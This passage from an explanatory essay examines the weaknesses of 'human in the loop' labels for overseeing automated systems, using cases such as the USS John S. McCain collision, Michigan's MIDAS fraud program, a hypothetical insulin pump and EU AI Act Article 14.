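The labels also set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. DiNapoli's example is the Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator described this as just pressing a button to authorise the weapon, with barely enough time for a human to react. An operator who presses the button whenever a light comes on counts as in the loop just as much as one who has studied the radar picture.

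Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) dealt with this problem by counting barely supervised weapons as out of the loop. This makes the label more accurate but harder to check, because people may reasonably disagree about whether ten seconds of supervision is too little.

Crootof and colleagues instead count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as "in the loop", including supervisors and people who rubber-stamp the result. They chose this definition because lawmakers often put people into automated processes without making sure those people can do what the lawmakers want. Someone who reads "human in the loop" in a policy therefore can't tell whether the person involved will be able to do the job.

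This is the most damaging complaint, because listeners are likely to assume the better meaning. If the hospital tells families that a nurse approves every large change in insulin, they will probably assume the nurse checks the patient first. The Citigroup trader and the nurse who gave 39 pills were also in the loop, and neither made the check an outsider would have expected.

### Decisions made before the loop starts

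DiNapoli also complains that the labels draw attention to the operator and away from the people who designed, tested and bought the system. On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The ship's new touch-screen steering system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in a backup manual mode, not knowing that this mode removed safeguards and let other stations on the bridge take over the steering.

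Steering control moved from one station to another without the crew realising it. According to Crootof and colleagues, the screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The crew thought they could no longer steer, and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that the design of the steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2019 that nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences. The Navy was planning to spend almost half a billion dollars on a modified version for its destroyers.

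The sailors were fully in the loop, since they were steering by hand. It is less clear that the label led the Navy to blame them. Navies held captains responsible for collisions long before anyone spoke of loops, and the Navy would probably have done so here without the label, although the label did nothing to correct the habit.

Some researchers add a fourth category for earlier decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a "human in command" as someone who decides at a high level how a system works. In the hospital, that would be the committee that allowed changes of up to one unit without approval and bought software that ignored feeding. With this category, an investigator would at least know to interview the committee as well as the nurse.

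### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names what happened to the *McCain*'s captain. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's main example is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

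A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job that left a person with nothing to do for hours, and it was predictable that someone in that job would look at a phone.

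Blame doesn't always stay with the operator. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight controls were flawed and that the company had misled regulators about them, which left pilots without adequate information. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Several governments had to investigate before the blame shifted, which is unlikely to happen for a nurse blamed for injuring one patient.

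The labels can add to this problem. DiNapoli quotes IBM's advice that human-in-the-loop approaches help ensure that "an actual person is accountable" for what an AI system does. That is reasonable if the person could have prevented the harm. But if the hospital names the nurse as the accountable person for every dose, it has decided before anything goes wrong who will take the blame.

In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had a choice. Their feelings matched their position, but people who feel they can't affect the outcome may stop looking for ways to do so. The finding concerns how overseers judge themselves, and an employer or a court may judge them more harshly.

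### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Green proposed that institutions take over much of the responsibility. An agency would need evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before it could rely on them to do so.

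The practice Green criticised is still spreading. In May 2026, Spatola wrote in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop was becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

Evidence from Michigan supports both sides. The state used a program called MIDAS to detect unemployment insurance fraud. MIDAS accused people, sent them questionnaires through mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case.

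Of every 1,000 accusations, about 930 were false when nobody reviewed them and about 440 when someone did. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, but if the comparison is fair, human review prevented about half of the false accusations, which is evidence that oversight can help a lot. Still, an error rate of about 44% is unacceptable in a program that takes people's wages. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Anyone satisfied with that promise would have missed the question of why Michigan was using such an inaccurate program at all.

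### Different reasons for having a person there

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers rarely explain what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles:

- correcting the system's errors
- acting as a backup when it breaks down
- giving reasons for its decisions
- protecting the dignity of the people it affects
- taking responsibility for the outcome
- standing in as proof that somebody has done something about the risks
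- slowing the process down
- keeping a job that a machine could take
- helping users deal with the system

Each role needs a different design. A nurse who is there to correct doses must be able to change them and must know whether the patient is getting food. A nurse who is there to explain a dose to the family needs to understand how the software chose it but doesn't need the power to change it. If the hospital mainly wants somebody to blame, the nurse only has to be present.

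One role of the human in the loop can also obscure another. Professionals who fear for their jobs may argue that a person is needed to catch errors, and both the fear and the argument may be justified. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), unions and their allies see human-in-the-loop laws as vital protection against job losses. One such law, which Washington State passed this year, requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. A physician who approved 200 of these decisions an hour would still have a job, but the review would do little for patients.

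DiNapoli's last complaint is that the labels lead people to start with the machine and then look for a place to put the human. Joseph Chapa makes the same point in the magazine Providence, and would first define the human's task and then ask where a machine could help. If the hospital starts with the pump, it asks who should approve the insulin rate, whereas if it starts with the nurse's task of keeping the patient's blood sugar safe overnight, it almost immediately has to consider food.

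### Judgment and responsibility instead

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes a different objection, that "loop" wrongly suggests a person continuously oversees each attack, which isn't true even of many conventional weapons. He would rather talk about human judgment and responsibility. In one of his examples, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft find the bombers and fire by themselves. The commander uses judgment in authorising the mission and is accountable for the result.

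Horowitz accurately describes how weapons work, and confusion about the loop has led officials to believe in a rule that Directive 3000.09 doesn't contain. But the words he prefers are even less informative. He says a human is always responsible for the use of force. If that is true of every weapon, it can't help anyone distinguish a rifle from a drone that picks its own targets. Saying that an operator is on the loop is more informative because it could be false.

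The hospital would have the same problem. A doctor used judgment in prescribing the insulin and is still responsible for it at 2:05, but that doesn't help the patient.

Horowitz also wants to let the Pentagon adopt autonomous weapons faster. That doesn't make him wrong, but people who want to slow adoption have reason to keep terms that make it easy to see when a person has been removed.

### What the labels do well

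That visibility is probably the best thing about the labels. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North America's defence, told a Senate committee that the military had to get away from the "human in the loop" and move to a "human on the loop". Senators could see, without understanding radar networks, that machines would start doing things that had previously needed a person's permission. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could have described both the old arrangement and the new one.

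The labels help campaigners and negotiators for the same reason. Human Rights Watch could explain in three short definitions which weapons it wanted to ban. When negotiators dropped the UN draft rules' requirement for a human to check each target this September, a news agency could report the change in a sentence. Unions can also tell their members whether a law keeps a person in the process.

"In the loop" also sets a useful minimum when one act is irreversible, because people can test whether the act really needs approval. If an organisation can't truthfully claim to meet that minimum, the public learns something important. Even Horowitz, who finds the phrase awkward, accepts that it arguably makes sense for nuclear weapons. But the captain of the *Vincennes* met the same minimum and still shot down an airliner, so it can't be the only safeguard.

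The labels are therefore better for showing that a person is absent than that a person is effective. Someone out of the loop can't stop the act, but knowing that someone is in the loop leaves most of the important questions open. Several other schemes are meant to answer them.

### Four functions instead of one loop

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level from fully manual to fully automatic. Elish notes that their approach treats automation as a matter of degree. For the insulin system, the result looks like this:

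| Function | What happens on the ward | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A sensor tests blood sugar every hour | High for blood sugar; the nurse has to check the feeding tube |
| Analysing information | Software estimates where blood sugar is heading | High |
| Selecting an action | Software chooses the rate, and the nurse approves large changes | High for small changes, medium for large ones |
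| Carrying out the action | The pump delivers the insulin | High |

This is much better than the labels because it separates the nurse's approval from the source of the error. The nurse helps select the action, but the missing fact, that the tube had blocked, belongs to the first function. Asking the nurse to approve small changes as well would add work without helping the software detect the blockage, and it might not help the nurse notice it either.

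The scheme doesn't cover the nurse's circumstances, so the table would be the same for a nurse with one patient as for a nurse with twelve. It also leaves out the severity of an error, so a pump that gives vitamins could have the same four levels as one that gives insulin.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often prefer "meaningful human control", which DiNapoli traces to a 2014 briefing paper for an international meeting on autonomous weapons. Governments have never agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals from organisations that work on weapons. Three of the proposals require that a person be able to intervene, and one of those also requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area and enough time to deliberate. The United States has rejected the phrase, partly because many existing weapons couldn't meet such a standard.

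DiNapoli proposes a looser test, under which control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can exercise it by designing and testing the system, taking part in its operation or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. Taking part and supervising are roughly the old "in" and "on" the loop, as DiNapoli acknowledges. Counting design and testing as control is new, and it gives designers and testers a share of the responsibility.

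This standard may give too much weight to the engineers' work. By this standard, the C-RAM can be under meaningful human control even in its fully automatic mode, because engineers wrote and tested the rules it follows. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none during an attack. The hospital example shows why. Suppose engineers had tested the insulin software on records from 10,000 nights, and the feeding tubes had worked on all of them. More such tests would have increased everyone's confidence without revealing the danger of a failed tube, so they couldn't have replaced a nurse who looks at the tube.

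In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise by setting two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

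The insulin system fails the tracking condition. Everyone involved wants a patient without food to get less insulin, but the software can't respond to that reason because it has no data on feeding. Whether the system meets the tracing condition depends on who knew the data was missing. If an engineer knew and accepted the risk, the overdose traces to the engineer. If nobody had thought about feeding, perhaps it traces to no one, and the hospital has what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

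This account implies, surprisingly but sensibly, that a pump that runs without supervision but reliably slows down when the feeding stops could be under more meaningful control than one with a nurse who taps "approve". But the account is hard to apply in advance, because the hospital would need to list the reasons and facts that matter, and a committee that had never thought of blocked tubes would leave them out. The account also does not specify how quickly anyone must be able to act.

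### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The nurse has this, provided the stop button works.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. The nurse lacks this at 2:05, because nothing on the screen shows that the tube has blocked.
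- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. A nurse who is nearly asleep in the tenth hour of a shift may not be able to.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A nurse who has to write a report after every override may prefer to leave the pump alone.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. If the nurse couldn't have known about the tube, they were neither effective nor morally responsible for the overdose. Unlike the loop labels, the test therefore guards against moral crumple zones. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

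The conditions also suggest repairs. An alarm on the feeding tube would improve epistemic access, and shorter shifts would help with self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy. The paper accepts that good design can't stop a person with bad intentions, though it may make good intentions more likely.

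Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the situation. A hospital could use this to set a low standard. The conditions also rest on the assumption that a person should oversee the system. A hospital could use them to find a better nurse for the job, or to make the job easier, without asking whether an automatic stop would be more reliable.

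### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 has the advantage of being law. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, the system must allow its overseers to do five things. For the insulin system they would mean roughly this:

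| What overseers must be able to do | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The nurse knows that the software ignores feeding |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The nurse remembers that a confident proposal may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse understands what "five units an hour" means for this patient |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The nurse refuses the change or sets another rate |
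| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The nurse stops the pump without creating a new danger |

For the last item, a button that only turns the pump off may not leave it in a safe state, because some patients can become seriously ill after a few hours without insulin. The makers would have to add an alarm, or have the pump continue at a low rate until somebody takes over.

Awareness of automation bias may help less, since even doctors trained to evaluate AI output did worse when given bad advice. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that lawmakers named this bias but left out tiredness and lack of motivation, which can do as much harm.

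They also point out that the list covers a system's output but not its input. With the insulin system, the nurse could interpret "five units an hour" perfectly and still not know that the software had calculated it without any information about food. A strict regulator could require the makers to disclose this as one of the system's limits, while a lenient one could accept a single sentence deep in the manual.

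The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" adds to the uncertainty. European standards bodies are supposed to work out the details, but following their standards only creates a presumption that a system complies. In a dispute, courts would have to decide what effective oversight means, and Sterz and colleagues offer their four conditions partly to help them. The Act also requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so neither the manufacturer nor the hospital could leave everything to the nurse.

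None of this is binding yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to an insulin pump.

A hospital could connect the feeding equipment to the insulin pump, so that a blocked tube sounds an alarm and cuts the insulin to a safe rate. This repair wouldn't change the loop labels, but the tracking condition and the table of four functions both point towards it because they draw attention to information the software lacks.
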